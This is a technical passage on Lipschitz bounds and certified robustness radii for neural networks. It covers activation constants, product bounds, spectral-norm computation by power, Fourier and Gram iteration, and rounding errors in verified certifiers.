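The sigmoid $s$ has slope $s(t)\,(1 - s(t))$. Since $s(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, this slope is at most 1/4, which is the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant. Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, $\tanh(t) = 2s(2t) - 1$. Doubling the input and doubling the output each double the Lipschitz constant, so the constant for tanh is 1.

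GELU and Swish, which are common in recent networks, have slopes above 1 at some inputs. For positive $t$, both functions lie below the line $y = t$ and approach it as $t$ grows, so they must rise faster than the line over some range. If GELU's Lipschitz constant is taken to be 1, the result may be too small to be an upper bound, by a factor of up to 1.13 per layer, or about 4.3 over twelve layers.

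The review by Luo and colleagues also corrects two constants in earlier papers. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid's constant as 1, but Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) had already listed the correct value, 1/4, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, give 1 for softmax, where the correct value is 1/2. A bound that uses too large a constant still holds, but using 1 for the sigmoid makes the bound four times larger per layer. The small digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues attacked had two hidden layers of sigmoid units, so its bound would be 16 times too large. With ten sigmoid layers, the bound would be about a million times too large.

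### Softmax and max-pooling

Softmax is not elementwise. It turns a list of scores $z$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so every output depends on every score. Its Jacobian has entries $p_i(1 - p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the absolute values in row $i$ add up to

$$p_i(1 - p_i) + p_i \sum_{j \ne i} p_j = 2p_i(1 - p_i) \le \tfrac12 .$$

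The largest absolute row sum is the stretch factor in the $\ell^\infty$ norm. The Jacobian is symmetric, so its column sums equal its row sums and the $\ell^1$ factor is also at most 1/2. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, extends the bound to every $\ell^p$ norm, including the Euclidean one, with an inequality that interpolates between these two norms.

The constant cannot be lower than 1/2. When two scores are equal and far above the rest, their classes each have a probability close to 1/2, and raising one score while lowering the other changes the probabilities by nearly half as much. Nair tried this with ten scores, two at 0 and eight at −20, and measured a growth factor of 0.49999995. With three or more classes, the Euclidean factor never reaches 1/2 because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero.

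Nair lists nine earlier papers that assume a constant of 1, and one that reports 1/4. The 1/4 is the more serious mistake, because a bound built on it can be too small. If the network multiplies its scores by $\lambda$ before applying softmax, the constant becomes $\lambda/2$.

Max-pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its largest value, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the windows do not overlap. When one value can belong to $n$ windows, Tsuzuku and colleagues give a bound of $\sqrt{n}$.

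### The recursion and the product bound

Suppose that layer $k$ applies the weight matrix $W_k$, the bias $b_k$ and an activation $\rho_k$ with constant $c_k$. Write $h_k$ for its output when the network receives $x$, and $h'_k$ for its output when the network receives $x + \delta$. The size of the change after layer $k$ is $e_k = \|h'_k - h_k\|$, starting from $e_0 = \|\delta\|$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
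e_k &= \|\rho_k(W_k h'_{k-1} + b_k) - \rho_k(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)\| \\
&\le c_k\,\|(W_k h'_{k-1} + b_k) - (W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)\| \\
&= c_k\,\|W_k (h'_{k-1} - h_{k-1})\| \\
&\le c_k\,\|W_k\|\,e_{k-1} .
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality is the limit on the activation function. The bias then cancels, and the last step is the definition of the spectral norm. Applying the result to one layer after another gives

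$$\begin{aligned}
e_1 &\le c_1\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\| , \\
e_2 &\le c_2\|W_2\|\,e_1 \le c_2\|W_2\|\,c_1\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\| ,
\end{aligned}$$

and so on up to the last layer:

$$\|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\| = e_K \le \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,\|W_k\|\Big)\,\|\delta\| .$$

The expression in brackets is the product bound. The last layer usually has no activation, in which case $c_K = 1$. In a ReLU network every $c_k$ is 1, so the bound is the product of the spectral norms.

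This derivation contains no approximation. The product bound covers perturbations of every size at every input, whereas the Jacobian describes only small perturbations at one input. Computing the bound requires only the weights. The recursion also bounds the change at each hidden layer, and it can start in the middle of the network. For example, a rounding error in the output of layer 3 grows by at most the product of the factors for layers 4 to $K$.

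For the earlier example network, the product bound is $\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\| \approx 2 \times 6.71 \approx 13.4$. A perturbation of length 0.1 can therefore change the hidden values by at most 0.671 and the output by at most 1.34. The perturbation $(0.1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 1)$ changed the hidden values by 0.5 and the output by 0.72. The product bound is about 1.7 times the network's true Lipschitz constant of 7.91. With the same weights, replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid units would give a bound of about 3.4, and replacing them with GELU units would give about 15.1.

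The same recursion works in other norms, as long as the norm measuring one layer's output also measures the next layer's input. Gouk and colleagues focus on the $\ell^1$ and $\ell^\infty$ norms because the matrix norms are then column sums and row sums, which take only one pass over the weights. For the example network, the $\ell^1$ bound is $7 \times 2 = 14$ and the $\ell^\infty$ bound is $9 \times 2 = 18$. These bounds are not directly comparable with 13.4 because each norm measures perturbations differently.

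Scaman and Virmaux automated the calculation with an algorithm called AutoLip, which goes through a function's operations once and updates the bound at each step. It multiplies constants where one operation follows another and adds them where the function adds two branches. In one of their examples, $\ln(1 + e^{x/2}) + |x/2 - \omega \sin x|$ with $\omega > 0$, the first term has a slope of at most 1/2 and the second of at most $1/2 + \omega$, so AutoLip returns $1 + \omega$, which here is the exact Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues warn that in general the product need not be the smallest constant for the whole network, even when every factor is the smallest for its own layer.

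### The AlexNet measurement

Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurement of this kind on a large network, computing the spectral norms of AlexNet's five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The last column of the table shows the product of these norms.

| Layer | Layer bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
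| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The product is about $7.9 \times 10^5$. The bound is this large because it multiplies eight factors, even though no layer can enlarge a change more than elevenfold and the geometric mean of the factors is only about 5.5.

This product leaves out two kinds of layer in AlexNet, contrast normalisation and max-pooling. Contrast-normalisation layers divide activity by a measure of its overall strength. Szegedy and colleagues model such a layer as $x / (\epsilon + \|x\|^2)^\gamma$ and give it a factor of $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$ for $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, that factor is 1 if $\epsilon = 1$ and 10 if $\epsilon = 0.01$. Max-pooling can double the length of a change, because AlexNet's pooling windows overlap.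 They are three units wide and move two units at a time, so one value can be the largest in four windows and appear four times in the output. AlexNet's three pooling layers could therefore add a factor of up to 8, whereas Szegedy and colleagues count each as 1 on the grounds that max-pooling only selects some of its inputs.

Scaman and Virmaux later ran AutoLip on AlexNet with different trained weights and obtained $3.62 \times 10^7$, about 46 times the earlier product. The bound depends on the weights, so it can vary widely for the same architecture.

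Newer networks can have far larger bounds. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter transformer to predict internet text while limiting the norm of every weight matrix. A transformer is not a simple chain of layers, so they calculated the bound by adding the constants of some components and multiplying others. The version that matched an ordinary transformer's accuracy of 39.4% had a bound of $10^{264}$. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case.

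### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

A Lipschitz bound on the scores gives a distance within which no other class can score higher than the predicted one. Let $\Delta = f(x + \delta) - f(x)$ be the change in the score vector, so $\|\Delta\| \le L\|\delta\|$. If $c$ is the predicted class and $j$ is any other, the gap between their scores changes by $\Delta_c - \Delta_j$.

Each score can change by at most $L\|\delta\|$, which suggests that the gap could change by $2L\|\delta\|$. But the two scores cannot both change by that much, because $L\|\delta\|$ limits the length of the whole vector $\Delta$. For any two numbers, $(a - b)^2 = 2(a^2 + b^2) - (a + b)^2 \le 2(a^2 + b^2)$, and so

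$$|\Delta_c - \Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_c^2 + \Delta_j^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\| .$$

In the worst case, one score falls by $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt{2}$, the other rises by the same amount, and no other score moves. The difference of two scores is therefore a function with Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt{2}L$. At $x$ the predicted class leads every other class by at least the margin $m$, so no class can overtake it while $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\| < m$. This gives the certified radius of Tsuzuku and colleagues:

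$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can replace $L$. A looser bound makes the radius smaller, but the guarantee still holds.

At the input $(1, 1)$, the example network has a margin of 3. With the product bound of 13.4, the certified radius is $3/(\sqrt{2} \times 13.4) \approx 0.158$. The smallest perturbation that makes the scores equal has length 0.56, so the certified radius is valid but less than a third of the true distance.

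Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version for networks whose last layer is fully connected. Each score is then a row of the last weight matrix times the final hidden values, plus a bias. The difference between two scores depends on the difference between two rows, $w_c - w_j$. If $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, the gap between classes $c$ and $j$ changes by at most $L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_c - w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$. The certified radius is the smallest value of

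$$\frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_c - w_j\|}$$

over the other classes $j$. It is never smaller than the first version with $L = L_{\text{sub}}\|W_K\|$, because $\|w_c - w_j\|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}\,\|W_K\|$. In the example network the rows of $W_2$ are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their difference has length $\sqrt{5}$, and $L_{\text{sub}} = \sqrt{45}$, so the radius rises from 0.158 to $3/15 = 0.2$.

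If a network ends in softmax, the calculation should stop at the scores that go into softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so leaving it out does not change the prediction. Including it would halve the Lipschitz bound but also limit the margin to 1, the most that two probabilities can differ. The radius could then be at most $\sqrt{2}/L$, where $L$ is the bound without softmax. A margin of 10 before softmax gives a radius of $7.1/L$, five times that limit.

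For perturbations measured in another norm, Luo and colleagues replace $\sqrt{2}$ by $2^{1 - 1/p}$ and use the Lipschitz constant for the $\ell^p$ norm. The factor is 2 for the $\ell^\infty$ norm, where both scores can change by the full amount, and 1 for the $\ell^1$ norm, where the sizes of the two changes add up to at most that amount. In the example network, this certifies $\ell^\infty$ perturbations of up to $3/(2 \times 18) \approx 0.083$ per coordinate. Converting the Euclidean radius of 0.158 gives a larger bound here, because a change of up to 0.112 in each of two coordinates stays within that radius. With many inputs, the conversion shrinks the radius far more.

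Once $L$ is known, computing the certified radius takes only a subtraction and a division beyond the scores the network already computes. It doesn't require the true label, so it can be done for new inputs after deployment. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest using the radius to decide how much further checking an input needs. If the radius is large, a fast detector is enough, because only large perturbations could have changed the answer. Inputs with small radii can go to slower, stronger defences.

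### How small the radii are

For AlexNet, a margin of 10 and the product of $7.9 \times 10^5$ give

$$r = \frac{10}{\sqrt{2} \times 7.9 \times 10^5} \approx 9 \times 10^{-6} .$$

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, the smallest change to an image is one step in one colour of one pixel, which has length $1/255 \approx 0.004$. This is about 440 times the certified radius, so the certificate covers no change that an ordinary image file could contain. Certifying a perturbation of length 0.5 would require a margin of about 560,000.

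The adversarial images that Szegedy and colleagues made for AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.0065. If this is a root-mean-square change, as in their digit experiments, it corresponds to a length of about 2.5 for a 224 by 224 colour image. That is some 280,000 times the radius for a margin of 10. Between the two lengths the product bound gives no information about whether an adversarial example exists. (The attacks aimed at one particular wrong class, so shorter perturbations probably exist too.)

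The bound works better for smaller networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the tighter version of the radius to certify a digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers after ordinary training. The median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one brightness step in nine pixels. The attack algorithm DeepFool found adversarial perturbations with a median length of 0.97, about 80 times the median certified radius. Training networks specifically for large certified radii closes most of this gap.

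### Small bounds and large bounds

When Szegedy and colleagues published the AlexNet figures, they noted that a small enough bound guarantees that no adversarial examples of a given size exist, but a large bound does not imply that any do. For a perturbation size $\varepsilon$ and an input with margin $m$, the guarantee holds when $L$ is below $m/(\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon)$.

One reason is that the bound may be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Even a large true constant would not prove that a small perturbation can change the predicted class of a real image. The network may be steepest at inputs that look nothing like real images, or the scores may change without changing order, as they do along the example network's direction of greatest stretch at $(1, 1)$.

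A Lipschitz constant is also of little use for judging robustness without the margin. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 multiplies its Lipschitz constant and margins by the same factor, but leaves its predictions and certified radii unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore criticize training methods that limit the Lipschitz constant but ignore the margin, since a network could satisfy the limit just by scaling its scores down.

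A large certified radius does not mean that a classifier is accurate. A network that gives the same scores to every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and no perturbation can change its prediction. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a misclassified image with a large radius stays misclassified under every perturbation within that radius.

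## Computing the largest singular value of dense and convolutional layers

The product bound requires the spectral norm of every weight matrix. Standard numerical libraries can compute all the singular values of a dense layer's matrix, but the bound uses only the largest, which power iteration finds with much less computation.

### Power iteration

Power iteration starts from a random vector $v$ of length 1 and repeats three steps:

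1. Multiply $v$ by $W$. The length of $Wv$ is the current estimate of $\|W\|$.
2. Multiply the result by $W^\top$.
3. Divide by the length, which gives a new $v$ of length 1.

One round multiplies $v$ by $W^\top W$, which scales the component of $v$ along each right singular vector $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. The component along $v_1$ grows relative to the others because $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, so $v$ turns towards $v_1$. The division in step 3 keeps the numbers from becoming too large or too small to store.

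For the example network's matrix $W_1$, we start from the vector $(1, 0)$. Multiplying it by $W_1$ gives $(3, 4)$, whose length, 5, is the first estimate of the largest singular value. Multiplying $(3, 4)$ by $W_1^\top$ gives $(25, 20)$, which we scale to length 1 to get $(0.781, 0.625)$. Multiplying this vector by $W_1$ gives a vector of length 6.67, the second estimate. One more round gives 6.7077, and the true value is 6.7082.

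Each round reduces the component along $v_2$, relative to the one along $v_1$, by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. The error in the estimate depends on the square of that component, so it eventually falls by a factor of about $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^4$ per round. For $W_1$ this is $(1/3)^4 = 1/81$, and the error does drop from 0.036 to 0.00045 in the last round above. If $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ is 0.99, the factor is only 0.96 and each further correct digit takes about 57 rounds. (A near-tie is less harmful than that sounds. If the iteration lingers near $v_2$, the estimate is only 1% too low.)

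Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues ran power iteration on 100 random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). The method typically needed more than 2,000 iterations to reach the limit of numerical precision, and some runs needed up to 5,000.

### Why an unfinished run gives no upper bound

Power iteration approaches $\|W\|$ from below because each estimate is the length of $Wv$ for some unit vector $v$, and no such length exceeds $\|W\|$. If the iteration stops early, the estimate is too small, and a certified radius that relies on it may be too large.

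With the first estimate for $W_1$, the product bound of the example network would be $5 \times 2 = 10$ instead of 13.4. This still exceeds the network's true Lipschitz constant of 7.91, but only because the product bound is loose for this network.

The method can also fail completely if the starting vector is perpendicular to $v_1$. For example, if it starts from $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, its estimate for $W_1$ stays at $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ forever in exact arithmetic. A random start almost never has this problem, but anyone proving the method correct has to rule it out.

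### Convolutional layers and the reshaped kernel

A convolutional layer has few weights but a huge matrix. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. On a 32 by 32 image, its matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, with about 4.3 billion entries.

A common shortcut is to rearrange the kernel into a small matrix $R$, with one row per output channel and one column per weight in that channel's filter, and to use $\|R\|$ as the norm of the layer. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) warns that the two norms often differ considerably. For example, if the layer has a single 3 by 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1, $R$ is a row of nine ones, with norm 3. But the filter adds nine neighbouring pixels, so away from the edges it multiplies a uniform image by 9.

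The shortcut errs in the unsafe direction. At each position the layer multiplies one $k$ by $k$ patch of the input by $R$. An input that is zero outside one patch can already grow by $\|R\|$ at that position, so the layer's norm is at least $\|R\|$. Each pixel lies in at most $k^2$ patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to at most $k^2\|x\|^2$. Together these give

$$\|R\| \le \|W\| \le k\,\|R\| .$$

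For ten layers with 3 by 3 filters, the shortcut could make the product too small by a factor of up to $3^{10} \approx 59{,}000$.

The right-hand inequality gives an upper bound, and the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the size of the image. Other ways of rearranging the kernel give similar bounds, and one can take the smallest. Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, extends such bounds to layers that pad the image with zeros by relating the layer's matrix to a version with wrapped edges. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, replace $\|R\|$ with a norm of the kernel as a four-dimensional array, again with no dependence on image size.

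These bounds hold only if the norms of the small matrices are computed accurately. For one layer of the image classifier ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues found that a rearranged-kernel bound computed by power iteration was 2.03, which is lower than the 2.05 that power iteration on the layer itself had reached.

### Power iteration without the matrix

Scaman and Virmaux run power iteration on a convolutional layer without ever building its matrix. For an affine layer $f(x) = Wx + b$, define

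$$g(x) = \tfrac12\,\|f(x) - f(0)\|^2 = \tfrac12\,\|Wx\|^2 .$$

The gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wx\|^2$ with respect to $x$ is $W^\top W x$, the vector that one round of power iteration computes before rescaling. A deep-learning library can compute this gradient by running the layer forwards and then backpropagating. For $W_1$ at $x = (1, 0)$, the gradient is $(25, 20)$, as in the hand calculation.

The trick works for any padding and any stride (the number of pixels the filter moves at each step). The estimate still approaches the norm from below, so bounds that use it, including AutoLip's, are guaranteed only if the iteration has converged.

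### The Fourier method

Circular padding, which wraps the image around so that a filter leaving the right edge re-enters on the left, allows an exact shortcut. A wave pattern across the image has the value $e^{2\pi i(ur + vs)/n}$ at row $r$ and column $s$, where $u$ and $v$ are whole-number frequencies and $n$ is the image's width. Shifting a wave multiplies it by a constant. A convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of its input, so it turns each wave into a multiple of the same wave.

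With several channels, the input has one wave amplitude per input channel, and the layer multiplies the list of amplitudes by a small matrix

$$D_{u,v} = \sum_{p,q} K_{p,q}\, e^{2\pi i(up + vq)/n} ,$$

where $K_{p,q}$ holds the weights from every input channel to every output channel at offset $(p, q)$. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. The singular values of the layer are those of all $n^2$ small matrices together, and its norm is

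$$\|W\| = \max_{u,v} \|D_{u,v}\| .$$

The filter of nine ones multiplies a uniform image, which is the wave with $u = v = 0$, by $D_{0,0} = 9$. It multiplies a checkerboard pattern by only 1.

Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier formula of this kind for their AlexNet figures in 2013. Sedghi and colleagues proved the result for circular padding and reduced the computation to two lines of code, one for the Fourier transforms and one for the singular values. With $m$ channels in and out, this takes on the order of $n^2m^2(m + \log n)$ operations, compared with $n^6m^3$ for the full matrix. For the 64-channel layer above, that is roughly a million times fewer operations. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) uses a related technique, local Fourier analysis, to compute all the singular values in time proportional to the size of the problem.

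A stride above 1 makes some frequencies indistinguishable in the output, so their small matrices must be joined side by side. The 2013 formula covers this case. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) handles strides above 1 by reordering the columns of the layer's matrix, which leaves the singular values unchanged.

Most real layers pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the norm computed with circular padding can be too small. For a row of three pixels and a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, the norm is $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ with circular padding but 1.80 with zero padding. The circular norm is smaller because the filter stretches a pattern of alternating signs most, and that pattern doesn't fit on a circle with an odd number of pixels.

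For stride 1, we can fix this by placing the image on a slightly larger circle, with enough zeros between its right and left edges that the filter never reaches from one to the other. The zero-padded layer's matrix is then a submatrix of the larger circular one, whose norm is therefore an upper bound. In the example, one extra pixel gives a bound of 2.

### Gram iteration

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. Delattre and colleagues start with $A_0 = W$ and repeatedly compute

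$$A_{t+1} = A_t^\top A_t .$$

Each step squares every singular value, so the largest soon dwarfs the others. The method then takes the Frobenius norm, $\|A\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. Undoing the $t$ squarings gives

$$\|W\| \le \|A_t\|_F^{1/2^t} = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{2^{t+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{t+1}} .$$

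For $W_1$ the bounds are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083. Together with the third power-iteration estimate, this places the norm between 6.7077 and 6.7083.

The accuracy of Gram iteration doesn't depend on a gap between the first two singular values. In the worst case, all $r$ singular values are equal, and the bound after $t$ squarings is too large by a factor of $r^{1/2^{t+1}}$. With 1,000 singular values and ten squarings, the excess is at most 0.34%. On the random matrices that took power iteration thousands of rounds, Gram iteration reached the limit of precision in fewer than 15.

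Each round takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The numbers also grow quickly. Ten squarings turn 6.7 into about $10^{846}$, far beyond what standard 64-bit numbers can hold, so the method rescales the matrix at every step and reverses the rescaling at the end.

For convolutions with circular padding, Delattre and colleagues applied Gram iteration to all the small Fourier matrices in parallel. They computed product bounds for several image classifiers and divided each by the value from 100 rounds of power iteration on the zero-padded layers. The table shows the results for two of the networks, with computing times on one graphics processor.

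| Method | VGG-16: ratio | VGG-16: time | ResNet-152: ratio | ResNet-152: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration on each layer | 1 | 0.64 s | 1 | 3.01 s |
| Fourier, all singular values | 1.14 | 525 s | 1.92 | 725 s |
| Fourier with Gram iteration | 1.14 | 0.10 s | 1.92 | 0.26 s |
| Rearranged kernels | 23.9 | 0.47 s | 84,000 | 2.05 s |
| Closed formula | $4.9 \times 10^9$ | 0.03 s | $2.9 \times 10^{96}$ | 0.12 s |

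VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so a ratio of 23.9 means an average excess of only 28% per layer. The two Fourier methods agree, and their remaining difference from the first row comes mostly from the padding.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, extend the method to zero padding by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself. On random filters small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory, this was the most accurate of the methods they compared. The estimate from power iteration was still below the true norm after 100 rounds.

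The 2024 paper also gives a factor that corrects a bound computed for circular padding so that it covers zero padding or larger images. The published factor appears to be slightly too small. It depends on $\alpha$, which the proof takes from a theorem about sums of waves, but that theorem requires twice the value the paper uses. For a 224 by 224 image, 3 by 3 filters and five squarings, doubling $\alpha$ raises the factor from 1.005 to 1.013.

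### Rounding errors and verified certifiers

Gram iteration gives an upper bound in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors and bugs in an implementation can invalidate it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) found both problems in an existing certifier, a program that checks whether an input's margin is large enough for a given perturbation size.

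That certifier used power iteration and rescaled the vectors incorrectly when the weights were small. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of its last layer. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the Lipschitz constants computed by the certifier fell sharply. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and safe from perturbations of length up to 1.58. Attacks within that length succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

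Their replacement runs Gram iteration on exact fractions. To stop the fractions from growing without limit, it cuts each entry to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the norm of the discarded part. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the root from above. The program verifier Dafny checks the code against a mathematical definition of robustness, taking as axioms a few standard facts such as $\|M\| \le \|M\|_F$.

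The guarantee reduces certified accuracy very little. On a digit classifier trained for certification, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. The main drawback is computing time, which runs to tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) cuts this to 19.5 seconds by running the matrix products in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. It then adds a proved limit on their rounding error to the bound. On three image classifiers, the norms agree with the exact-fraction results to within about 4 parts in $10^{11}$. Simpler formulas such as the Frobenius norm of $W$ itself also give valid upper bounds, but on these networks they overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, which makes the product of the layer norms too large to be useful.

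Rounding also affects the network being certified. A network run in floating-point arithmetic isn't a Lipschitz function, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs. Murray found pairs of inputs that contradict the verified program's certificates. For normally built 32-bit networks, these pairs appeared only at radii of about $10^{-6}$ or less, far too small to matter in practice.

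Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors became large compared with the scores. For 24 of the certified images, a search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently.

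Murray's solution is to require a larger margin. For each competing class, the gap between the scores must exceed

$$L\varepsilon + E ,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz bound for that gap and $E$ limits the combined rounding error at the input and at any point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. A proof assistant has checked the theory, though not the Python program that implements it. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had found to be false.

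For the original digit classifier, the share of certified images falls only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For the CIFAR-10 network it falls from 46.1% to 18.9%, because the inputs have large norms compared with the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself gives a tighter value of $E$ and raises the share to 33.0%. With 16-bit arithmetic, the check certifies no images.

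## Residual connections, normalisation and attention

The product bound covers networks in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Most modern networks also have residual connections, which skip layers; normalisation layers, which rescale their input by its average size; and, in transformers, attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by each other. Each needs its own factor in the bound, and some of these factors are infinite unless the inputs are restricted.

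### Residual blocks

A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch $\varphi$, which usually contains two or three ordinary layers. The block computes $x + \varphi(x)$, so a perturbation $\delta$ becomes $\delta + \varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)$. The last two terms together have length at most $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\|\delta\|$. The length of the whole change therefore lies between

$$(1 - \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi))\,\|\delta\| \quad\text{and}\quad (1 + \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi))\,\|\delta\| .$$

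For fifty blocks with $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi) = 0.1$, the factor by which a perturbation's size changes is at most $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ and at least $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. Each perturbation reaches the upper bound if every branch is $\varphi(x) = 0.1x$, and the lower bound if every branch is $\varphi(x) = -0.1x$. If every branch rotates its input by 90 degrees and shrinks it to a tenth, the factor is $\sqrt{1.01}$ per block, or about 1.28 after fifty blocks. The Lipschitz constant of the branch is 0.1 in all three cases, but the growth differs because it depends on the direction of the branch's output relative to the perturbation.

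Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that skip connections make networks less robust and that residual blocks need tighter limits on their spectral norms. Residual blocks do need tighter limits if the upper bound is to stay small. A block's bound is 1 plus its branch's Lipschitz constant, so a bound of 1.1 limits the branch to 0.1, while a plain layer may have a constant of 1.1. But the bound does not imply that skip connections make networks less robust. With the branch $-0.1x$, for example, a residual block outputs $0.9x$, which shrinks perturbations.

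### Networks with several paths

Luo and colleagues give a rule for any network whose connections form no loops and whose branches meet by addition. List every path from the input to the output, multiply the Lipschitz constants along each path, and add the products:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{v \in p} \mathrm{Lip}(h_v) ,$$

where $h_v$ is the operation at node $v$. Two residual blocks in a row, with branch constants $a$ and $b$, have four paths. One skips both branches, two go through one branch each, and one goes through both. The sum is $1 + a + b + ab$, which equals $(1+a)(1+b)$.

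Fifty residual blocks have $2^{50}$ paths, about $10^{15}$, but the AutoLip algorithm computes the total over all of them in one pass over the network, without listing them. If a network concatenates two outputs instead of adding them, their factors $a$ and $b$ combine to give $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$.

A second rule applies when all paths pass through a single node, such as the addition at the end of a residual block. That node splits the network into two parts, and the product of their Lipschitz constants bounds the whole. Luo and colleagues describe this rule as significantly tighter than the sum over paths, but it is tighter only if the parts have better bounds than their own path sums. Multiplying those path sums gives the sum over all paths again, as it did for the two blocks above. For fifty residual blocks, each with the branch $-0.1x$, path sums give 117 with or without splitting. Multiplying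 the blocks' exact constants, 0.9 each, gives 0.005, which is the exact constant for the whole network.

### Normalisation with stored and computed statistics

Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch of examples. At test time it uses averages stored during training, so channel $i$ undergoes the fixed map

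$$z_i \mapsto \gamma_i\,\frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $s_i^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The map is affine, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $|\gamma_i|/\sqrt{s_i^2 + \epsilon}$. A channel that hardly varied in training, with $s_i = 0.01$ and $\gamma_i = 1$, gives a factor of nearly 100.

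It is better to merge this rescaling with the preceding weight matrix and take the spectral norm of the result. Suppose the normalisation after the example matrix $W_1$ multiplies the first channel by 2 and the second by 0.5. Multiplying the separate spectral norms gives $2 \times 6.71 = 13.4$. The merged matrix has rows $(6, 0)$ and $(2, 2.5)$ and a spectral norm of 6.38. This is smaller because the input direction that $W_1$ stretches most produces output mainly in the second channel, which the normalisation halves.

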